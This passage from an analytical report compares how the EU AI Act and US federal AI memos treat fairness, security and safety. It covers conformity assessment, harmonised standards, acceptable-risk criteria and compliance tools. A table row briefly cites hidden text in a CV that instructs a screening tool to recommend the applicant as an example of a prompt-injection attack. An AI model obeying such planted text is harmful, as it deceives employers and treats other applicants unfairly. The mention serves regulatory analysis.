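| 13, instructions | Agreement with experienced recruiters, and results by group where appropriate | Share of surges missed, and conditions in which the sensors become unreliable |
| 14, human oversight | A recruiter who reads rejected CVs and can overrule the tool | An operator who may have only seconds to react |
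| 15, faults and attacks | Hidden text in a CV that tells the tool to recommend the applicant | A frozen sensor, or false readings sent by an intruder |

Articles 11 and 12 would give both companies a file and a set of logs, which might look much alike from the outside.

The makers of the CV screener can collect most of their evidence from ordinary use. In the earlier hiring example, 1,710 applications were enough to detect a difference between selection rates of 30% and 24%. The makers still need to know each applicant's group and which applicants were qualified. Qualification is hard to determine because companies rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

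Suppose the gas network has 20 dangerous surges a year. To show with 95% confidence that the controller misses fewer than one in 10,000, its makers would need about 30,000 surges without a miss, which would take about 1,500 years. They would have to rely partly on simulated surges, or on a second safeguard, such as a mechanical valve that works without software.

Accuracy can also be misleading here. If the controller takes one reading a minute, it takes 525,600 a year. If each surge lasts for one reading, a controller that never closed the valve would still be right 99.996% of the time. A competent provider would instead report the share of surges missed. Articles 13 and 15 call for "relevant" metrics and information about dangerous circumstances, so an attentive regulator could object to the accuracy figure if they understood gas networks well enough to see what was wrong with it.

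The human oversight requirement in Article 14 creates another difficulty. It calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings a system to a halt "in a safe state". A recruitment team can switch off its CV screener and read the CVs itself. Engineers who switch off the gas controller have to decide whether to leave the valve open, which might burst a pipe, or closed, which might leave thousands of homes without heating in winter.

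The best argument for the common wording is that no single threshold would make sense for both systems. Article 8 requires providers to consider a system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so the gas company can't reasonably copy the recruiter's tests. But words such as "appropriate" leave the hardest decisions to the provider or to technical standards.

### Where the law makes evidence cheaper

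Under Article 42, the law presumes that a system meets Article 10(4) if providers train and test it on data that reflects the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting in which they intend it to be used. Article 10(4) requires the data to take account of that setting. The presumption doesn't cover the duty to look for bias. A hiring system trained and tested on applications to French hospitals could qualify for the presumption for use in those hospitals and still disadvantage older nurses.

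The Act provides broader shortcuts for security. A system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Article 15 security requirements that the certificate covers. The 2026 amendment added a rule for products that come under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Products that meet that law's conditions also satisfy Article 15 on security. The EU's legislators explain in the preamble that this rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act and that they repeated it to make it more visible.

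The amendment partly removed a legal obstacle to testing AI systems for fairness. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as information about ethnicity, religion and health, which bias testers often need. The original AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, a limit that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had objected to in 2021. The new Article 4a also lets deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

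Article 4a allows companies to process this data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate for the purpose. The company has to restrict access, use techniques such as replacing names with codes, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary. The final text kept that standard. Article 4a doesn't require the newly included companies to test for bias, but it allows providers of high-risk systems to begin preparing before their deadlines.

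Article 42 has no comparable shortcut for rare failures. A system gains no presumption of conformity by surviving a million simulated emergencies or by having an independently tested backup. A harmonised standard could eventually provide a presumption for the risk management and robustness requirements it covers, although this would depend on what the standard required.

Other provisions might help. Makers of Annex I products can combine the AI Act's tests and paperwork with those already required for product safety, and a company with good accident-prevention methods can reuse them. The 2026 amendment also expanded real-world testing before sale. This may expose common faults, but a few months of testing in one gas network would probably include only a handful of surges. Reports of serious incidents could be more valuable because they cover rare failures from many companies, but they arrive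 after someone has been harmed.

The Act's different treatment of the properties isn't necessarily favouritism. Legislators can change the data protection law that hindered bias testing, but the obstacle to testing for rare failures is mostly statistical, and no amendment can raise the number of surges from 20 a year to 30,000. The EU could still do more to help with the cost of testing, for example by paying for shared simulators or giving engineers access to anonymised incident reports.

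Producing fairness evidence faster doesn't necessarily hurt safety. Engineers could use the saved time for safety tests or for more fairness charts, and Article 10 doesn't specify how much bias testing is enough.

### Critics of the approach

Academics have mostly debated whether a law built for product safety can protect people's rights. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace the high-risk regime to the EU's general system for products such as lifts and toys. In that system, lawmakers set essential requirements, and the manufacturer checks its own product against them because it knows the design best. For medicines, by contrast, a public authority assesses the product before it goes on sale.

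Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also noticed that some duties in the draft were less strict than they sounded. Training data had to be complete and free of errors, but under a recital it only had to be "sufficiently" so, in view of the system's purpose. The final Article 10 qualifies the requirement with "to the best extent possible". They also found no explicit discussion in the draft of models that leak personal data. The final text is stronger on this point, since Article 15 mentions confidentiality attacks.

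Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, criticize the idea that AI becomes trustworthy once experts judge its risks acceptable. They found this idea in the 2019 guidelines and in the draft Act, whose requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable is still in Article 9. In their view, trustworthiness needs continuing checks, communication and accountability, so a provider can't fully establish it before a system goes on sale. They add that citizens may judge a risk differently from the engineers who assess it.

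They then reviewed research on trust in government AI, starting with 541 papers and keeping 71. The results were mixed. In one American study, people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from human experts, but in another they trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones. None of the 33 empirical papers they kept had studied EU citizens, so there was little basis for predicting whether Europeans would trust AI that counted as trustworthy under the law.

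The Act partly addresses the point about continuing checks, because Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life and providers have to monitor their systems after sale. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, which is about digital health, takes a more favourable view. It treats trust and trustworthiness as parts of one social process, and reads the Act as an attempt to connect a person's decision to trust with the response of whoever is trusted. This interpretation makes the EU's aim more coherent, but a hospital still has to decide how many missed diagnoses are acceptable.

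Laux and colleagues report that Nathalie Smuha, Karen Yeung and others had also objected that the draft let providers decide how much risk is acceptable, even though providers have a financial interest in selling the system. The usual reply, which also underlies EU product law, is that the manufacturer knows its product best. That is a good reason to have a gas company's engineers list the ways their valve could fail, but a weaker reason to let the company decide what risk of explosion is tolerable. A catastrophic failure could easily harm the public more than it harms the company.

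Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if lawmakers ignore the structural differences between the two legal traditions. They attribute this partly to path dependence, the tendency of institutions to continue as they began. In another version of the argument, they compare the Act to a musical medley and warn that it may deliver too little of both product safety and rights protection. They suggest adjusting the law, and their criticism doesn't imply that every combined rule must fail.

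Several critics, then, worry more about rights than about safety. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes the point in terms close to Power's theory of auditing: "The obligations that bite hardest are those you can audit." Its examples are risk management plans, quality systems and technical documentation. It objects that enforcement relies on product inspectors and standards rather than on an authority that could forbid a use of AI, although it acknowledges that some parts of the Act move towards protecting rights.

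This only appears to contradict the worry that fairness testing will displace safety testing, because fundamental rights include much more than fairness between groups. The CV screener could select men and women at identical rates and still reject some applicants for reasons nobody can explain and others based on private information the employer had no right to use. Its makers could then show an auditor equal selection rates but have no answer for a rejected applicant, just as the makers of the gas controller could report excellent accuracy without any evidence about surges.

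## How conformity with the AI Act is assessed

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, a provider has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets Articles 9 to 15. For most systems in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment alone. A single assessment covers fairness, security and safety, so it matters how closely the assessor looks at each.

There is little evidence from real assessments, because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. But the procedure sets out what an assessor has to examine, and the standards and guidance published so far show how that might work in practice.

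### Three routes through Article 43

The assessment procedure depends on why a system counts as high-risk. Systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which range from critical infrastructure to the courts, go through internal control under Annex VI, in which the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. The emergency-call software, the CV screener and the gas valve controller from the earlier examples would all follow this procedure.

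Point 1 of Annex III covers biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces from a distance. Their providers can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII, but only if they have applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can write as a substitute. A provider must use a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied only part of a standard. The provider can choose any notified body, unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, in which case a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

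AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, is assessed under the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a system that falls under both Annex I and Annex III is also assessed under the product's law.

This way of distributing outside assessors is strange if the concern is catastrophic failure. The gas company assesses its own system, while a company that sells face recognition may need a notified body. Face recognition raises serious questions about surveillance and unequal error rates, but it is unlikely to cause a disaster such as a gas explosion. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other areas of Annex III. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough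 capacity, so a shortage of assessors could be a reason to let the gas company continue assessing itself.

A provider that passes the conformity assessment signs an EU declaration of conformity, takes responsibility for the system's compliance and adds the CE mark. The declaration covers the Act as a whole. It lists the standards the provider used and any notified body, but gives no separate results for fairness, security and safety, so a buyer can't tell from it which property had the weakest evidence.

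The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. A CV screener can therefore be updated every week without a new assessment each time, but the original assessor has to judge changes that haven't happened yet.

### What the assessor examines

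Annex VI requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, examine its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verify that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. None of these steps requires a new test of the AI system, but the documentation should include the results of the tests that Article 9 requires before sale.

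Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to these tasks. It comes from a pilot of the country's regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out the rules with help from officials and technical advisers. For the management system, a provider goes through the 13 elements in Article 17. For the documentation, it collects its files, checks that they cover every requirement, and assesses each requirement by a suitable method, such as reading documents, running trials or testing the system. It also keeps a record of this work. Once a provider has completed all three tasks, the assessment "will be understood to have been carried out and passed". AESIA presumably means a provider that has found no failings, but no one else has to confirm the result.

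The assessment therefore depends heavily on the contents of the file, which Annex IV lists. The evidence required differs somewhat for each property. For fairness, the provider must give the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts" and the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. For security, the provider must describe the "cybersecurity measures put in place". For safety, it must give its metrics for robustness, describe its risk management system, and set out foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk. The provider must also give metrics on the other requirements, which could cover security tests.

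Annex IV calls for group comparisons more explicitly than anything in Articles 9 to 15. The makers of the emergency-call software would have to include their accent figures in the file, but they might give the gas leak only a sentence, or omit it if they hadn't thought of it. However, Annex IV also requires providers to explain why their performance metrics are appropriate. A gas company would find it hard to justify using accuracy as the metric for a controller that scores 99.996% but never closes the valve.

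Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body. It submits its technical documentation and details of its quality management system, and declares in writing that it hasn't made the same application to another body. The notified body decides whether the management system meets Article 17, then examines the documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data it needs for its task. It may ask for further evidence or tests. If the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

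Access to the model is harder to get than access to the data. The notified body can examine a trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it makes a reasoned request. An assessor looking for bias can therefore start with the data. An assessor who suspects that the model would behave differently in conditions missing from the data can test it by running it, but has to exhaust the other reasonable means before examining its parameters.

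Under Annex VII, if a system fails the assessment because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again, and the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data. The annex has no equivalent rule for a backup that doesn't work, although the notified body must give detailed reasons for any refusal.

Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in Annex I products. During that time, the notified body periodically audits the provider to check that it still applies its management system, and may retest the AI system. Annex VII doesn't set an interval for these audits or mention unannounced visits. For medical devices, AESIA describes both annual audits and unannounced visits. Unannounced visits are an obvious precaution after a French company hid the real contents of its breast implants from its auditors.

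| Route | Documents | Management system | Tests of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider examines its own file | The provider verifies it, with no outside audits afterwards | No new tests required; the provider relies on results in the file |
| Notified body (Annex VII) | The body examines the file and, where relevant, the data | The body approves it and audits it periodically | The body may request tests, and must run its own if it isn't satisfied |
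| Product law with a notified body (Annex I, Section A) | As under Annex VII, alongside the product's own file | As under Annex VII, since the 2026 amendment | As under Annex VII, plus any tests in the product law |

Every assessment route requires someone to review the technical documentation and the quality management system. Only a notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests has to run its own.

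### Where product law leaves gaps

The product route is the hardest to follow because each product law has its own procedures. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped these procedures in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. All four researchers work at the German Accreditation Body, which checks whether certifiers are competent, but they were not writing on its behalf.

The paper's table lists the assessment procedures down the side and the product categories of each law across the top. A cross shows that a manufacturer may use a procedure for that category, and small numbers show which procedures it has to combine and which are alternatives. Most of the procedures come from eight modules, labelled A to H, that the EU reuses across its product laws. For example, a toy maker that applies harmonised standards checks its own production under Module A. If it does not apply them,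 an outside body examines the design under Module B, and the toy maker then checks under Module C that its production matches the design.

Annex VII of the AI Act closely resembles module H1, in which a notified body examines both the organisation and the design. Jacobs and colleagues found that few product laws offer H1, the exceptions being those for lifts and cableways. Many of the other modules involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system.

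Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single examination can't settle how an AI system will behave later if the system keeps learning or nobody can inspect its workings. One examination may be enough for a pressure cooker, since the thousandth one behaves like the first. An assessor of such AI systems also needs to know how the company deals with changes and surprises. For example, a system can learn from skewed feedback and become more biased over time, so weak checks on the organisation could hurt fairness as well as safety.

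The most striking gap concerns custom-made medical devices, which are made for one particular patient. An AI component in a medical device is high-risk only if medical device law requires an outside body to assess the device. Among custom-made devices, the law requires this only for implants in Class III, the highest risk class. Other custom-made devices are exempt even if their class normally needs outside assessment, so Articles 9 to 15 don't apply to their AI components either.

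Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions about treatment, where a wrong decision could kill the patient. They think legislators probably didn't intend the gap and call for an urgent correction. They don't estimate how many such devices exist, so the gap may be small in practice. The 2026 amendment appears to leave the gap open, because the definition of high-risk still depends on whether the product law requires an outside assessment.

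The same dependence creates a wider problem. Legislators wrote most of the product laws without AI in mind and used other dangers to decide which products needed outside assessment. If a manufacturer adds AI to a product that was considered harmless enough not to need outside assessment, the AI Act doesn't automatically require it. Machinery law partly fixes this by requiring outside assessment when a self-learning component performs a safety function. Most of the other laws that Jacobs and colleagues examined have no similar rule, and the amendment has since moved machinery out of this route.

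Jacobs and colleagues also argue that AI in toys, some watercraft and other products can be high-risk even if the makers can avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Read strictly, Article 6 would exclude this AI from the high-risk category, because outside assessment is not compulsory. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because Article 43 limits when makers of high-risk products can use this exemption from outside assessment, and the limit would be pointless if using the exemption stopped a product from being high-risk. The amended Article 43 fits their interpretation. It still lets these manufacturers assess themselves if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements.

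Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, the provider verifies its quality management system once, without the continuing audits that Annex VII requires. The provider must still monitor its system after sale, and market surveillance authorities can still ask for the file, but no outsider routinely checks that the monitoring takes place. That would be a serious omission for an ambulance service whose engineers had promised to test the unranked list every winter.

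### The warning about the amendment

Jacobs and colleagues completed their study while the 2026 amendment was still a proposal, and warned about it. Under the original Article 43(3), a notified body on the product route had to apply the parts of Annex VII on documents and tests, but not the part on the quality management system. The Commission proposed adding an assessment of the management system, which answered one of the study's criticisms, but also proposed deleting the sentence about documents and tests.

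This would have mattered most for manufacturers that use Module H, which relies on quality assurance alone. Suppose a company adds an AI system to a motorboat to steer it away from swimmers. Under the proposal, a notified body could have approved the company's procedures for designing and testing the system without checking whether the boat avoided swimmers. Jacobs and colleagues wrote that the original law sometimes allowed assessors to examine the system without examining the organisation, and that the proposal would "invert this vulnerability".

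The EU's legislators didn't adopt the deletion. The final Article 43(3) keeps points 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 of Annex VII, on access to data, further tests and access to the model, along with the retraining rule in point 4.6. It also adds point 3, on approving the management system, and point 5, on auditing it afterwards. On paper, a notified body on the product route must now examine both the organisation and the system, and keep auditing the organisation after the sale. This goes further than the original law or the proposal that Jacobs and colleagues criticised.

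Their concern still partly applies, because the notified body has to run tests only if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. A body that is short of time, or doesn't understand how boats detect swimmers, could accept a well-written test report without running its own tests. Toy makers and boat builders can also sometimes avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. No notified body then examines the system, so the content of the standards matters more than the content of Annex VII.

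### Standards for the system and for the company

The harmonised standards are supposed to turn the vague wording of Articles 9 to 15 into something an engineer can follow. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021 to write them. The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Following the standards gives a system a presumption of conformity, which the Commission explains shifts the burden of proof to authorities, who have to show that the system fails the requirements. A provider can comply without using the standards, but it then has to show that its system meets the requirements.

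The committee was slow, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC created a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They also agreed to skip the usual final vote on a standard if its public consultation, known as the enquiry, had a positive outcome. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC described these measures as exceptional and argued that the consultation kept the process open, but an engineer who spots a missing hazard during the consultation might have to wait for the next version to see it added.

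Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, sets out the position in July 2026. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | "AI trustworthiness framework": logging, transparency and human oversight | In development |
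| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

The standards partly separate fairness, security and safety, which the Act groups together. Bias and cybersecurity each have their own document, so a company might well give them to different people, which is the better arrangement under the multitask model. The series with "trustworthiness" in its name covers none of the three properties directly.

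None of the major European projects on the data sheet has "safety" or "robustness" in its title, although the Commission asked for specifications on robustness. Titles are weak evidence, since other standards may cover the material. If they don't, the general standard on risk management will have to cover most of what concerns gas leaks, while bias has its own standard.

The first standard to be finished, EN 18286, applies to companies rather than AI systems. CEN's page for it, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), describes it as a standard for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. The October 2025 draft defined quality as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. It covered management responsibility, staff competence, suppliers, incident reports and consultation with people whose fundamental rights might be at risk. The verification and validation clause, the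 closest to testing, took up about one page out of more than fifty. That is reasonable for a management standard, which requires a company to organise its testing and leaves the content of the tests to other documents.

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had published the reference to EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal. This was the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. Companies that follow it can be presumed to meet the AI Act's duty to have a quality management system. They could therefore get this presumption for how they organise their work before they could get it for how they handle risk, bias or attacks.

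This order of events fits the idea that procedures are easier to standardise than properties. A more ordinary explanation is that the committee had existing standards to build on, while nobody had a comparable template for the rest of the work. The draft includes tables matching its clauses to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI. The Commission had decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not sufficient by itself because its goals and definitions don't match the Act's.

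The timetable for standards matters most to providers of biometric systems. EN 18286 alone doesn't let them use internal control, because that option depends on standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. If neither those standards nor common specifications are ready when the duties begin in December 2027, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need an assessment by a notified body, so a delay would increase outside scrutiny.

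The Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards organisations refuse its request or miss their deadline, or if their standards don't comply with the request or "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". In each case, there must also be no suitable published standard and none expected within a reasonable time. Poor treatment of safety is not a separate ground, though a standard that dealt with safety very poorly would probably fail to comply with the request.

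The process of drafting the standards has also attracted criticism. In 2025, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the process is transparent, inclusive and accountable. The Ombudsman published the result on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters more for these standards than for one that sets the dimensions of a plug, because some of them affect how much danger the public must accept.

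### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The draft standard on risk management reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers must also identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, test the system, and decide whether the remaining risk meets their criteria. The process covers health, safety and fundamental rights together.

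Two companies could follow this process and reach very different standards of safety. Suppose both make gas valve controllers for networks that each have 20 dangerous surges a year. One company accepts missing one surge in 10,000, or an average of one every 500 years in a single network. The other accepts missing one in 100, or one every five years. To support its claim, the first company needs to test about 30,000 surges without a miss, while the second needs only about 300. Both end up with a criterion, a test plan and a complete file.

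The draft offers some protection against this because providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A company could hardly defend one miss in 100 if ordinary mechanical valves do far better. But the draft defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which needn't include the latest experimental research. This definition offers little guidance where good practice for testing rare failures barely exists, as with many new uses of AI. The draft also defines verification broadly, so it can involve tests, inspections, alternative calculations or a review of documents.

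There are good reasons to leave the levels unspecified, besides the difficulty of finding one number for both recruiters and gas companies. Stating an acceptable number of unlawful rejections per thousand job applicants would be strange, and the draft has a separate annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights. A published limit could also become a target, so that a company capable of one miss in a million would stop at the permitted one in 10,000. And many people would object to a committee of technical experts deciding how many deaths are tolerable.

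That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the company decides if the committee doesn't. Smuha, Yeung and others objected to this when the Act was a draft, since the company profits from the sale. A regulator who wants to challenge a rate of one miss in 100 also needs a benchmark. Aviation's numerical targets at least require engineers to say how far their evidence falls short, even where testing can't verify that the targets are met.

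Experience with medical devices is often the best argument for flexibility. ISO 14971, that industry's risk management standard, also requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and specifies no levels, and the AI draft borrows some of its definitions. But a notified body reviews higher-risk medical devices, with exceptions such as custom-made ones, and can object to a lax criterion. The gas company under internal control has no such reviewer. Flexible criteria and self-assessment may each be defensible, but together they leave the decision about acceptable risk almost entirely to the seller, at least until an inspector asks for the file or an accident happens.

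A sensible compromise would be to leave levels out of the general standard and set them in particular sectors where people could die. The draft leaves room for this by noting that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems. Someone would still have to write those rules for gas networks and ambulance services.

### Preparation before the deadlines

It is unclear how many notified bodies will be ready in time. Bodies that already assess products under the laws in Section A can also assess compliance with the AI requirements if authorities have checked them against certain conditions in the AI Act. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in those products begin. Capacity can be limited even in established fields. According to AESIA, Spain has only one notified body for medical devices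 under the EU's 2017 regulation.

The competence of certifiers seems less worrying, at least on paper. Jacobs and colleagues compared the accreditation standards that European experts recommend for each procedure. For Annex VII, certifiers should meet a standard for certifying products, which suits them to judging technical evidence as well as the organisation. Some product procedures refer to a standard for auditing management systems, but with added requirements for product knowledge. They concluded that these arrangements are generally well suited to AI. But an accreditation standard can't create experienced staff, and few people have assessed both unequal error rates and rare failures in gas networks.

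Spain's sandbox lets companies practise for a conformity assessment. The main examples in AESIA's guide are a smart insulin pump and a biometric system for recording attendance at work, so it covers both product safety and biometrics. Companies can later use documents from a sandbox to help show that they comply, and notified bodies have to take these documents into account. AESIA stresses that its advice isn't binding, and plans to update it for the amendment. The guide is evidence of how officials expect an assessment to work, but it doesn't show how companies in the pilot divided their testing between fairness, security and safety.

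Many smaller companies will probably start with a free online tool. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 such tools, chosen from an initial 45. The most visited had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Eight of the tools are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as model documentation or benchmark results. The researchers recorded which articles each tool covers. They also completed each of the eight questionnaires for six imaginary AI systems, including one that screens CVs, and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

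Ten of the 12 tools cover the rules on prohibited uses and on which systems are high-risk, but only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15. Seven of the eight questionnaires, including one from the European Commission, cover none of these articles. Tao and colleagues conclude that many tools stop where compliance starts to require evidence. Answering a few questions is enough to classify a gas valve controller as high-risk, but not to determine whether it works.

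None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot classified the same system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on an older language model and as high-risk when it ran on a newer one. In the 48 reports, an average of 65% of sentences contained hedging words such as "may". Some hedging is appropriate in legal advice, and the researchers treat this figure as a rough indicator. They warn that relying on such tools could create "a false sense of compliance".

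This evidence concerns software that gives companies a first orientation, and a tool designed only to classify systems need not do more. Still, the pattern bears on the prediction that attention moves to whatever is easiest to check. Five tools cover Article 10, which contains the duty to look for bias, and four cover Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the two articles get almost equal coverage. Far fewer tools examine any evidence about a system than identify its legal category, and this gap affects both the CV screener and the gas valve.

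## US federal agencies: two risk categories merged into one

The rules for US federal agencies allow a comparison of AI regulation before and after two risk categories were merged, which isn't yet possible in the EU. In 2024 the agencies had to sort their riskier AI into two categories, one for safety and one for rights. A year later the White House combined the two categories. The rules cover only the government's own use of AI, and they exempt intelligence agencies and national security systems.

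The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, wrote *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21.

### From two definitions to one

In M-24-10, OMB called AI "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation that had a significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. A system could be both, and OMB's two lists of examples had the same entry for medical uses.

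If federal agencies had run the systems from the earlier examples, the gas valve controller would have been safety-impacting and the CV screener rights-impacting. The emergency-call software would arguably have been both, since it is part of an emergency service and affects who gets help first. Under M-25-21, all three could be "high-impact AI", which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB also tells agencies to deploy "trustworthy AI", a term the EU often uses.

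The two categories were never fully separate. Nine minimum practices applied to both, and six more applied only to rights-impacting AI. No practice applied only to safety-impacting AI, so the merger provides no evidence of what happens when agencies lose a dedicated safety rule. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as state laws on frontier models.

### What OMB kept and dropped

M-25-21 has seven minimum practices. The table compares their content with that of the earlier fifteen.

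| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test in conditions as close as possible to real use, and show that risks are sufficiently reduced | Develop tests and risk plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Reworded, less demanding |
| Impact assessment | Includes ways the AI and the wider system could fail | Includes effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Kept, but failure modes dropped |
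| Independent review | Covers the impact assessment and test results | Covers the impact assessment; an official then signs to accept the risk | Reworded |
| Discrimination | Rights only: compare performance across demographic groups and reduce harmful gaps | Describe data on protected groups and planned measures against unlawful discrimination | Group comparison dropped |
| Monitoring | Watch for changed effects on rights and safety; retest at least once a year | Test and review periodically "where feasible" | Kept, but annual minimum dropped |
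| Attacks | Monitor for AI-specific attacks and defend against them | Monitor for adverse effects on security | Reworded |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions that need extra human oversight; provide a fail-safe if nobody can step in quickly | Provide suitable oversight, and a fail-safe "when practicable" | Kept, less demanding |
| Operator training | Periodic and specific to the system | Periodic and specific to the system | Kept |
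| Appeals | Rights only, where practicable | All high-impact AI, when appropriate | Extended |
| Consultation | Rights only: consult affected communities and, where appropriate, ask for public feedback | All high-impact AI: let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate | Extended and reworded |
| Notice of adverse decisions, and opting out | Rights only | Not among the minimum practices | Dropped |

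The biggest loss for fairness is that agencies no longer have to compare groups. An agency with a CV screener previously had to check whether the tool was less accurate for women than for men. It must now describe what its data contains about protected groups and what it plans to do about any discrimination it anticipates, and it can do both without calculating anything.

Safety lost a less conspicuous requirement. M-24-10 required agencies to consider how their AI could fail, both alone and because of its users or other circumstances outside the system. Of the old requirements, this was the most likely to make someone at the ambulance service think of a gas leak. The new impact assessment mentions effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but not safety. Agencies still have to test a safety-critical system before using it, but none of the seven practices requires them to look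 for unusual failures.

Even the old testing requirement had a weakness here, because tests that resemble real use as closely as possible will mostly cover ordinary conditions rather than rare ones. Neither memorandum sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of trials.

OMB removed the group comparison, which we might expect to be the last thing to go if merging the categories had moved effort towards whatever is easiest to audit. The wording suggests that politics had more to do with the removal than the merger did. OMB could have extended the group comparison to all high-impact AI, as it did with versions of appeals and consultation, which had also applied only to rights-impacting AI.

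OMB's edits to a list of AI risks that appears in both memoranda support the same conclusion. In the new version, OMB deleted the word "equity" and replaced outputs that "have a discriminatory effect" with outputs that discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic. The old wording better fits a gap in selection rates, which is a difference in effect. OMB did not change the lines about unreliable and unsafe outputs.

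### Which uses count as high-impact

Merging the categories also changed how agencies decide which AI uses are covered. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, describes a move from AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome to AI that is the principal basis for it. M-24-10 already used the phrase "principal basis" in its definitions, but it applied the broader wording to its list of uses that OMB presumed to be risky. M-25-21 applies the narrower test to its list as well.

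Agencies can also take a use off the list more easily. Under M-24-10, an agency's chief AI officer had to make that decision personally, based on a documented risk assessment, and report it to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the decision if it asks.

In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, criticises the narrower test. She argues that because AI often informs a person who makes the final decision, it can be very hard to say whether its output was the principal basis, and much easier to say whether AI was involved at all.

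This probably matters more for the CV screener than for the gas valve. A controller that closes a valve by itself is plainly the basis for the action, but a recruiter can say that the screener only advised. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that the government's personnel office has told agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. An agency that accepts this advice wouldn't have to apply any of the seven practices to such a tool.

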